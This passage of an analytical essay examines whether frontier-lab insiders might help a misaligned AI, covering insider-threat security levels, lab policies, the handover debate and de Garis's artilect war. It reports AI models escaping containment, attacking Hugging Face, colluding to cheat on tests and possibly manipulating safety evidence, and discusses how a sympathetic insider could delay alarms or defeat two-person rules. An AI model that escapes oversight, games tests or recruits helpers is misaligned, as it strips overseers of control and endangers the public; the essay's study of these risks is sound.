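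His aims were mostly humanitarian. He pointed out that 150,000 people died every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, all still alive, to live until superintelligence could save them. He also feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which builds machines from individual molecules, and thought superintelligence had to arrive first. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* cites his prediction that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. But his commitment to superintelligence didn't depend on people surviving. Even if it were certain to exterminate humanity, himself included, he thought creating it might still be a goal everyone could share, because dying to make something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

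Yudkowsky's belief began to weaken on the point Bostrom had challenged. When he revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he still thought a superintelligence would probably be highly ethical, but he no longer assumed that its ethics would resemble kindness or love. He added that if no objective morality existed, he would choose a future of endless growth for every human. *Creating Friendly AI*, from the same year, treated benevolence as something designers had to build in. Yudkowsky eventually decided that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless people first aligned it with human values. Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky now puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and wants an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research.

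Konstantinou notes that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, and Truthdig accuses them of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern about safety. If that's right, Yudkowsky changed sides without first becoming more attached to the human species as it is. He changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do to people, and a lab employee could also be persuaded to ask that question.

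Yudkowsky had years to reconsider because no AI at the time could ask for his help. Someone at a frontier lab today who held his 1998 views might have only an evening to reconsider. Yudkowsky also helped AI development after he changed his mind. In 2010, when he was already warning about the danger, he introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel at a party, and Thiel gave the company $2.25 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once joked that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI.

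### Leaks and protests since 2025

Lab employees who have recently protested in public have mostly wanted more caution. Fortune (2026) reports that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that this alarmed many researchers there. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier lab employees signed a letter prompted by growing concern about the risks.

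OpenAI fired three employees who had allegedly broken company rules out of caution about AI. *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the information allegedly went to an outside AI safety group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. They answered the allegations in a public letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a statement. If the allegations are true, the three took much the same risk as Lemoine, but they did so because they thought AI might be dangerous to people, whereas he thought people might be mistreating an AI.

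No comparable story seems to have emerged about an employee who obstructed a model's retirement, leaked material for a model's sake or helped a system evade its operators. Companies may have removed one of the motives. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so an employee fond of an old model would have less reason to smuggle out a copy.

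The known cases still don't show that almost everyone who breaks the rules does so for safety. Whistleblowers usually want their complaints heard, while someone helping an AI would want to keep it secret, so the two groups could be closer in size than news coverage suggests.

### How much the lack of a case proves

The lack of a known case is some evidence against the idea that many successionists are eager to free AIs without being asked. Some lab employees have had access to valuable model weights for years, and a public release would be hard to hide. But conditional successionists may have thought that no model so far deserved to be freed.

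It says much less about how successionists would answer an AI that asked for help, because few or none of them have faced that choice. Suppose misaligned AIs had approached five successionist employees and all five had refused. Even if each successionist had a 45% chance of agreeing, five refusals in a row would happen about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

So even five refusals would make only rates above about 45% look unlikely. The public doesn't know of any such request.

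Companies might also miss a case or keep it to themselves. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of its models had been colluding to cheat on tests. An employee who did nothing except stay silent for a model would leave even less to notice. Suppose four employees had secretly helped an AI, and that companies caught half of such people and made half of those cases public. Each helper would then have a 25% chance of becoming known, and the chance that the public had heard of none of them would be

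(1 − 0.25)⁴ ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. Governments have kept such cases quiet for much longer. The FBI questioned Theodore Hall about atomic spying in 1951, but the public didn't learn what he had done until the 1990s.

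## Why does an insider's sympathy matter more than a member of the public's?

In 1944, millions of people admired the Soviet Union as much as Theodore Hall did, but he was one of the few who could tell it how to set off a plutonium bomb, because he worked at Los Alamos. A sympathetic employee at a frontier lab might be just as valuable to a misaligned AI.

A misaligned AI would struggle to find a substitute for a sympathetic insider, meaning someone with trusted access to an organisation's systems, information or decisions. Very few people can decide whether a lab shuts a model down or how it trains the next one. Members of the public could also help the AI by sending it money, running errands or arguing its case online, but almost anyone can do these things, so an AI that couldn't find a sympathiser could pay or trick a stranger instead.

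### What each kind of insider can affect

| Role | What they can affect | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Whether anyone notices a problem, and how fast the company responds | Colleagues, records and automatic alarms |
| Research staff | The weights, the training of new models and the results of safety tests | Access controls and review by colleagues |
| Executives and owners | Which models the company builds, releases or shuts down, and how closely it watches them | Boards, other investors, the law and their own staff |
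| Advisers and outside investors | What politicians and the public believe, and which companies get money | Rival advisers, elections and other sources of money |

The employee with the message on the screen probably has one of the first two jobs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why the weights matter so much. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has a model's weights needs only its architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND expected running a model to cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Prices have changed since, but running a model is still far cheaper than training one.

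Research staff can also affect models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems working inside labs could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their safety. The people who run training and testing could do the same. If a researcher who thought AIs should choose their own goals played down a worrying test result, managers might release the model believing it was safe.

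Executives make decisions that no engineer can. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said it did not plan to release an internal model it called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model seemed more powerful than Mythos, the company's best at the time. An engineer who disagreed with that decision could have argued or resigned, but different executives could have released the model.

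Advisers and outside investors influence events more slowly. Some of the think-tank staff at Daniel Faggella's New York symposium may one day advise a legislator on whether AIs should be able to own property or refuse deletion. A law granting those rights would help every later AI, including misaligned ones, even if the adviser never spoke to any of them. But other people could see the advice, argue against it and repeal the law.

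### How RAND grades insider risk

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. It sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, and set out five matching security levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends these levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Such knowledge is valuable because, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

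At the first two levels, a company follows ordinary good practice. Serious protection against insiders starts at level 3, with a formal insider-threat programme and rules about who may see which information. Levels 4 and 5 include government-standard vetting, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies might need government help to reach these levels, and that the restrictions would probably change how they operate.

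Insiders are a bigger risk to know-how than to weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, but a researcher can remember a new technique and mention it in conversation. The experts in the 2026 study thought that even the weakest category of attacker could feasibly get such secrets by targeting the people who know them. Clarence Hiskey's unplanned outburst about the atomic bomb was a leak of this kind.

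RAND's security levels measure how well a company protects its secrets, but some of the most useful help for a misaligned AI wouldn't involve taking any. For example, a security engineer could see signs of an escape and say nothing. The 2024 report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, not tampering with a model. A lab could therefore reach a high level and still be exposed to a sympathiser who stayed quiet or influenced training.

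### What Anthropic has promised about its own staff

The security part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard aims to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminals, terrorists and the company's own employees. Anthropic narrowed that aim on 14 May 2025, when it was about to apply ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect that day, excluded "sophisticated" insiders.

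The policy defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. They have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who have neither. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic calls the exclusion of sophisticated insiders a "minor revision" and says the earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

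The revision matters a lot for the danger from sympathisers because it left out the employees whose help would be most useful to a misaligned AI. Outsiders don't know how many such employees there are. If most researchers can request temporary access, the standard covered few of the people with useful access.

The exclusion limited what Anthropic promised, but the company may have done more. In October 2024 it published plans that included a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks. It also planned to remove permanent high-level access to the weights and require more than one person to authorise access.

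Some invented figures show how much such a rule can help. Suppose 200 people can each reach the weights alone, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing to help an AI that asks. The chance that at least one of them agrees is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. If the company cuts the number with access to 20, the chance falls to about 2%. If it keeps all 200 but requires two of them to act together, the chance that at least two are willing is also just under 2%. The second result assumes that willing people are scattered at random. Two friends who had talked each other into successionism could defeat a two-person rule much more easily than strangers could.

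The calculation also lets the AI ask all 200 people, which would be reckless, because any of them might report it.

People at other companies may have useful access too. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that "insiders" in the policy can't reasonably include staff at Amazon and Google, which provide computers for Anthropic's models. On that reading, the exclusion for sophisticated insiders doesn't cover them, so Anthropic would have to defend its weights against them unless another exclusion applied.

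A few contractors at data-labelling firms used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The improper access lasted several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company then contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and the contractors seem to have wanted to use the models rather than free them. But Anthropic learned of the misuse from a tip, and someone secretly helping an AI would try hard to prevent one.

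Anthropic now recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. Version 3.4 covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as AI itself. A company with such a system should show that "even malicious employees" with the most access would get little help from it in causing a catastrophe. Its controls should make it hard for anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around its rules on using the models. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

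Anthropic has set itself a goal it calls "eyes on everything". By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". It treats this as a public target rather than a firm commitment.

Records like these should make it harder to copy weights or alter a training run unnoticed. They would help less when an insider deliberately ignores an alert, because an engineer who reads it and does nothing looks much like one who misunderstood it. The AI that searches the records might also be misaligned. Anthropic warns that, at this stage, AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety, so people would still have to check the AI doing the searching.

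### Decisions that break no rules

Security controls enforce a company's policies, but executives and owners set them. An executive who wants an AI to have more freedom can openly shrink the team that monitors it, release it sooner or give it wider access.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Someone at the company points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said so.

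Competition is a plausible reason for the change, and there's no sign that anyone made it out of sympathy for AI succession. But a successionist in charge of a lab could loosen its rules and give the same reason. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether that reason was the real one, and so might most of the staff.

Such a decision might not count as active collaboration, because the owners are among the people entitled to control the AI. If they let a model choose its own goals, it isn't acting against their wishes when it does. But the danger falls on the public, who mostly had no say, so the decision would be closer to a few people handing over control on everyone else's behalf.

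An owner who does this could matter more than an employee who breaks a rule, because an owner can change how a company treats every model it builds for years, while the employee can help one system once or twice before somebody notices. But there are far fewer owners. If fifty people have this kind of power, and successionism is as common among them as the rough estimates suggest it is among AI developers, only one or two of them would hold the view.

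Even those one or two would face checks on their power. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some directors. The company promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report breaches, and have outsiders review its procedures about once a year. At OpenAI, according to its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards and a board committee oversees how the leadership responds.

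These checks have gaps. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about a risk report and then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' AIs already pose. OpenAI's leaders can reject their advisers' recommendations.

Boards don't always prevail either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Colleagues can be a powerful check, but in this case they used their power to protect an executive from the board. Founders can also keep control through their shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the shareholder votes in Google's parent company, so other investors can't outvote them if the two agree.

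The law is harder for owners to ignore, but it leaves them a lot of discretion. OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary, although EU law requires frontier labs to adopt a policy of this general kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under Californian and EU law. It covers publicly available models and, in some cases, the danger that models used inside the company will evade oversight. These requirements could catch an owner who recklessly ignored an obvious danger, but they would do less to stop one who made a series of small changes, each with a respectable business reason.

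Openness is probably the best protection against an owner, because journalists, regulators and rival companies can object to a decision they can see, and a later board can often reverse it. They can't do either if an employee helps the AI in secret.

### Does a capable AI still need human helpers?

In 2026, AI models repeatedly exceeded their limits with no known human accomplice. The attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

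On 20 September, another OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

These models did not need a sympathetic engineer, and companies now give AI systems a lot of access. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and misuses that access on its own initiative. Such a model is already an insider, so a lab employee's password might add very little to what it can do.

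But getting past a barrier is much easier than keeping power afterwards. People found out about both OpenAI incidents, investigated them and changed the systems involved. After the September escape, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models. To last, a misaligned AI would have to prevent responses like these, and a human ally could still help with that.

OpenAI described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the company now trains models offline and automatically stops a job if monitoring shows a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, model output stops.

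The 35-second shutdown begins only after the decision to stop the model, and OpenAI's staff had earlier taken weeks to notice the models that colluded on tests. If the person on duty sympathised with an AI and waited three hours before raising the alarm, the delay would be about 300 times as long as the shutdown itself. Automatic stops are worth having because they take some of these decisions away from individuals, but people still choose what triggers them, who may grant exceptions and when to restart the model.

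AI also depends on chips in buildings that people own, guard and repair. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security at its data centres to its goals. An escaped AI might rent or steal computing power elsewhere, but the owner of those machines could switch them off after discovering what was running. An owner who knew and chose to leave them on could help the AI more than many stolen passwords would.

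Better isolation may make the people who can override it more valuable to a misaligned AI. If a model has no connection to the outside world, its best remaining way to reach it may be a person authorised to move things in and out. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

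Legal authority may be the hardest thing for an AI to obtain without human help. It might forge an instruction, but it can't legally hold office in a company or own a data centre. A chief executive can order staff to stand down, assure a regulator that a system is working as intended, or go to court to keep it running. So as AI gets better at hacking, an engineer's access to systems should become less useful to it sooner than an executive's legal authority does.

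Companies might have ordinary reasons, such as speed, to let AI systems decide when to halt other AI systems. If they did, a misaligned AI would have one fewer person to win over.

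## Will politics divide into pro-AI and anti-AI camps?

No political party has so far supported insiders who might favour a misaligned AI. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis has predicted for decades that people who want to build humanity's successors and people who oppose them will form rival movements and fight a war in which billions die. When AI became a political issue in 2026, people argued mostly about jobs, electricity bills, children and the power of a few companies, and hardly anyone asked voters to support AI replacing humanity.

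### De Garis's artilect war

De Garis spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains in Japan, the United States and China. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he predicted that machines modelled on the brain would become the main issue in world politics during the 21st century. His term "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", means a machine vastly more intelligent than any person.

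His 2005 book *The Artilect War* divides humanity into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans want to stop them, and Cyborgs hope to become artilects by adding machine parts to their own brains. Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) compared the book to the premise of a summer blockbuster, but accepted that de Garis was serious. The reasoning, as de Garis sets it out in *The Artilect War*, a later paper with the same title, runs roughly as follows:

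1. Computers will far outstrip the brain. De Garis puts the brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second (10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections that signal ten times a second). A handheld device that stored one bit on each atom could manage 10⁴⁰.
2. Brain science will show engineers how to turn that speed into intelligence. Artificial brains will become the world's largest industry, and neither the companies nor the rival armies of China and the United States will be willing to stop.
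3. As household robots get cleverer each year, people will ask what happens to humans as the "Number 2 species", and political parties will form around the answers.
4. Alarm will turn to panic. People will assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories.
5. Terrans will realise that they can win only before artilects exist. They will plan to seize a world government and kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs, who will see this coming and arm themselves.
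6. With the weapons of the late 21st century, the war will kill billions.

De Garis expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020, and they came nowhere near it. That error hardly matters, since AI became very capable anyway. His predicted death toll is less well supported, because he gets it by extending a graph that runs from 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The graph leaves out the sixty years between 1945 and his book, when the countries with the most destructive weapons in history avoided fighting one another directly.

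The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which depends on how many people the Terrans expect an attack to kill. De Garis writes that they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of human lives. Suppose an attack was certain to prevent artilects and would kill 5 million of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, it would save lives on average if the Terrans put the chance of extermination above about 0.06%. If the attack started a war that killed 3 billion, the chance would have to be above 37.5%. A lower chance would be enough for Terrans who also cared about future generations, but they would still have to believe that the war would prevent artilects. The Cosmists' preparations, which de Garis thinks make the war so deadly, are therefore also a good reason for the Terrans not to start it.

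De Garis thinks the Cyborgs would make the conflict worse, although some of them argue that if everyone became an artilect there would be nothing to fight over. In VICE's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he imagines parents adding a grain of computing material to a newborn baby's brain, which would give the child far more processing power than any human has. He says the baby would no longer be human. He expects that Terrans would see little difference between such a child and a machine, and that the more of these children they met, the sooner they would attack.

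De Garis himself couldn't settle on a side. He was awed by what artilects might become and horrified by the war he expected over them, and he kept building artificial brains while warning about it. In 2000 he told the Discovery Channel that he was glad he would die peacefully in his bed, but feared for his grandchildren. He used to end his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. The vote was usually between 60/40 and 40/60, which he took as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. But he also noticed that most people were as ambivalent as he was, and ambivalent people are usually less eager to fight.

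Even if de Garis is right about the war, it would start without anyone helping a misaligned AI. The Terrans attack before any artilects exist, to stop the Cosmists from building them. Collaboration would become a danger later, because Cosmists who expected their neighbours to kill them would have a strong reason to switch on whatever they had built, aligned or not, and ask it for protection.

### Fighting over feelings, or over a transfer of power

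Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who studies sentience, expects a conflict over AI that could arise without godlike machines. He told the Guardian in November 2024 that he foresaw "social ruptures" between people who believe AIs can feel and people who think this is a delusion. The first group would accuse the second of cruelty to AIs. Countries might disagree about this as they do about the treatment of animals, and families might too if one member had grown close to a chatbot.

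Blake Lemoine's dispute with Google was a small version of this. Birch's forecast is more relevant to collaboration than de Garis's, because someone who thinks a particular AI is suffering has a reason to help it now. However, concern for an AI's welfare doesn't give them a reason to let it rule.

Émile Torres suggested a third cause of conflict in an October 2026 essay on whether the arrival of superintelligence would lead to war. Torres complains that people who want AIs to run the world haven't thought about how the transfer would unfold, and reckons that nearly all of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people don't want it. Torres doubts that enthusiasts could win them over by explaining the benefits, because most people don't want to live as uploaded minds or settle other galaxies. The essay is speculative, and Torres advocates nothing beyond debate and persuasion.

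A few people imposing an irreversible change on an unwilling majority is a more believable cause of violence than de Garis's two armies, because it could happen without a mass movement in favour of the machines. But Torres overstates how united the opposition is, and people can only resist a transfer of power that they notice. If governments and companies handed decisions to AI one department at a time, there might never be an obvious moment to object.

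### The handover debate of autumn 2026

Torres was responding partly to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six authors published in July 2026. In their plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it. Under the plan, humanity hands power to the AIs once they have proved trustworthy. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

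Part of the plan addresses the fear that drives de Garis's Terrans to attack, which is that they will soon be too late. Each country could destroy the computers its rival had built since the deal, either through kill switches or because the data centres stood in a third country, so neither would have to strike early to avoid being left defenceless. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, explained this to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

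In October, Scott Alexander defended a handover of control to aligned AIs in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Alexander separates this from successionism, because handoverists still put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Alexander describes five arrangements, including "President Claude" and "Parliament of Angels". In the boldest, called "God", people would satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

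The best argument for handover is that the alternatives may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that hardly anybody wants handover, but thinks every other plan he knows of is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence at all. If AIs could outthink every official and general, those people might keep their titles but lose any real power. It would then be better to choose the new rulers carefully than to end up obeying whichever AIs happened to be in place.

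A second argument appeals to results. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes people who compare governing to driving. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer, they say, it makes sense for humans to drive much less. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, so the comparison supports letting AI carry out many tasks but gives little reason to let it decide their purpose.

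Ruxandra Teslo's essay of 11 November makes the strongest case against handover. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Kokotajlo's own forecasts make these questions harder to answer. He warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens who have lost their jobs and are "just mouths to feed", yet in his scenario only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The rest live well on a public dividend, but they could no longer strike if somebody cut it.

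The argument then moved beyond AI safety blogs. On 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote on X that it was "critically important" for everyone thinking about AI to know the word "handoverism". On 1 December Marshall (2026) wrote in TIME, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that key decisions across global society might soon pass from humans to machines.

In between, there was a public row about Anthropic. Mills reported on 25 November that some of its employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei replied on the day of Mills's report that it was "absurd" to suggest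 he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Mowshowitz thinks this matches what Amodei has always said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest the opposite.

Handover seems to have more support in the field than successionism. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the labs, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, accept some version of it. This is one newcomer's impression, and much of the support may be reluctant. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, says the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over the running of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That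 AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

Handing power to an AI differs from helping one seize it. In Alexander's version of a handover, people first convince themselves that the AI is aligned and then deliberately give it power. The escaped AI that messages a lab employee has not been checked this way, and nobody with the right to give it power has offered it any. An employee who supports a handover therefore has a good reason to refuse to help.

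The distinction would be harder to apply if a misaligned AI won power through a process that looked legitimate, for instance by faking its safety tests or deceiving voters. Anyone who knew about the deception and kept quiet would be collaborating, even if the vote looked lawful.

### What people actually divided over in 2026

De Garis treats whether to build godlike machines and whether to risk living under them as one question, but in 2026 people answered them separately. The last row of the table below uses a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults, which Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world*.

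| Who | Build superintelligence? | Let it run society? |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis's Cosmists | Yes | They would accept the risk |
| De Garis's Terrans | No | No |
| The *AI 2040* authors | Yes, but not before 2040 | Yes, once it is trustworthy |
| Scott Alexander | Yes, with time to align it first | Yes, if it is aligned |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta | Yes | No |
| Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll | No: 58% would press a button to stop AI advancing | No: 59% reject living in a world run by it |

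Altman and Wang are racing to build superintelligence but say that people must stay in charge of it. *AI 2040* proposes holding superintelligence back for years and then letting it govern. A war between builders and their opponents would put Altman on the same side as the Cosmists, though he may not see them as allies.

The poll's 58% to 42% split looks like the votes at de Garis's talks, but the 42% includes people who are unsure, and probably many who like today's AI products and don't want to create gods. The poll's other results are more lopsided: 68% want humans to make all major decisions, 67% take a negative view of an AI-run future, and 72% oppose legal rights for AI, which suggests that the believers in Birch's quarrel would start as a small minority. Only 20% would welcome a world without work. These answers measure people's preferences, not how much they would do about them, and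 few voters in Lakshya Jain's poll ranked AI among their top issues.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections of November 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, the effect of data centres on utility bills, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly.

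Most of these disputes allow for compromise, since a government can compensate workers, set an age limit for chatbots or make a data centre pay for its own electricity. No compromise is possible on whether humanity should have a successor, which is partly why de Garis expects that question to end in war. But the question doesn't affect anyone's bills, and no major party has taken it up.

Resentment of the people building AI may be a more dangerous source of conflict. Tao Lin, who works on Anthropic's safeguards team, said in an interview that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable. Teslo quotes him as adding, "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," and saying that he wouldn't meet those people because he lived in a bubble. Teslo also mentions a poll in which 17% of voters supported the killing of a health insurance executive. If anyone carries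 out the assassinations de Garis predicted, it could easily be because they lost their job.

Some politicians use language that a Terran would recognise. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, who may run for president in 2028, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposes an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. It also covers beneficial uses of AI, which a strict Terran would not want to promote. Altman, Wang and Amodei all say they want humans in charge too, so Burnham's principle doesn't separate the industry from its critics. The two sides are more likely to disagree about who checks that the companies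 really intend to keep humans in charge.

The clearest evidence against de Garis's picture of two opposed camps is a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised on 18 November. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, two groups de Garis would have expected to be enemies. They presumably signed for different reasons, but both objected to one company deciding alone how much risk everyone else should bear.

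Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar distinction in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is being reckless should resign and warn the world. Alexander opposes it and wants to keep open a fallback plan in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin finds this far more thoughtful than the crude nationalism of some technologists, but thinks the two positions amount to the same thing, because both trust a small group of good people to build dangerous AI before bad people do. His concern is who gets a say, which matters both to people who hope for superintelligence and to people who dread it.

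A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected this kind of argument to win elections. The reader wrote that if voters distrust AI companies and candidates compete to sound tough, the simplest promise is a government takeover of the companies. A state that took them over might keep building the same systems, which would satisfy neither Cosmists nor Terrans.

De Garis placed the war he predicted in the second half of the century, so one year's events can't show that he was wrong. Kokotajlo expects political factions to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" by 2037 in his scenario. If hardly anybody had a job left to defend, people might well stop arguing about jobs and start arguing about who should rule.

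### Would open factions produce more helpers?

A pro-AI movement would give successionists allies and enemies, which they now largely lack. A sympathetic employee would have friends who shared the cause and perhaps expected their help, and people are more likely to act on a belief when a group expects it. If the movement's opponents talked about shutting down AIs that its members considered conscious, or threatened the members themselves, their abstract belief about AI's future could turn into the kind of grievance that drove Klaus Fuchs and Ana Montes to spy.

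On the other hand, people who join a movement openly are easier to watch. Suppose again that 200 successionists have useful access to a lab and that 1% of them, or two people, would help an escaped AI. If a movement doubled their number to 400 and raised the share willing to help to 3%, there would be twelve helpers. But if 300 of the 400 declared themselves, and their colleagues watched them closely enough that none could act, the remaining 100 would supply three helpers, only one more than without the movement. The people who kept quiet might also be the most determined, though. Soviet intelligence took a particular interest in American Communists who hid their membership, and an AI looking for help would have the same reason to prefer successionists who hid their views.

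A legal movement would also give sympathisers an alternative to illegally helping a misaligned AI. People who believed that AIs deserved rights or power could march, stand for office and draft laws. Their leaders would have a strong motive to discourage crime, because if an escaped AI hurt people and a known supporter was found to have helped it, no legislature would vote to give AIs more authority for a long time. A handover movement that thought it was winning might therefore quickly report an employee who was hiding an escaped system.

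That restraint would last only while supporters believed they could win by persuasion. Two-thirds of Americans oppose an AI-run future, so some supporters might soon give up on persuading them. Others might decide they didn't need to do anything. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observes that organisations end up speeding AI along and giving more of themselves to it, whatever they set out to do. He also quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. Builders like these wouldn't join a pro-AI faction, and most would probably refuse to give an escaped AI a password. But if they thought it was bound to win, they might see little point in raising the alarm.

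## What does fiction about humans who betray humanity suggest?

Novelists and screenwriters have usually imagined people who knowingly serve a nonhuman power. They make better villains than people who merely see little point in raising the alarm. These stories can't show how often anyone would do this, but they suggest what might happen to those who did. Such people might quarrel with their allies, or their masters might discard them once they were no longer useful.

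### The Earth-Trisolaris Organization

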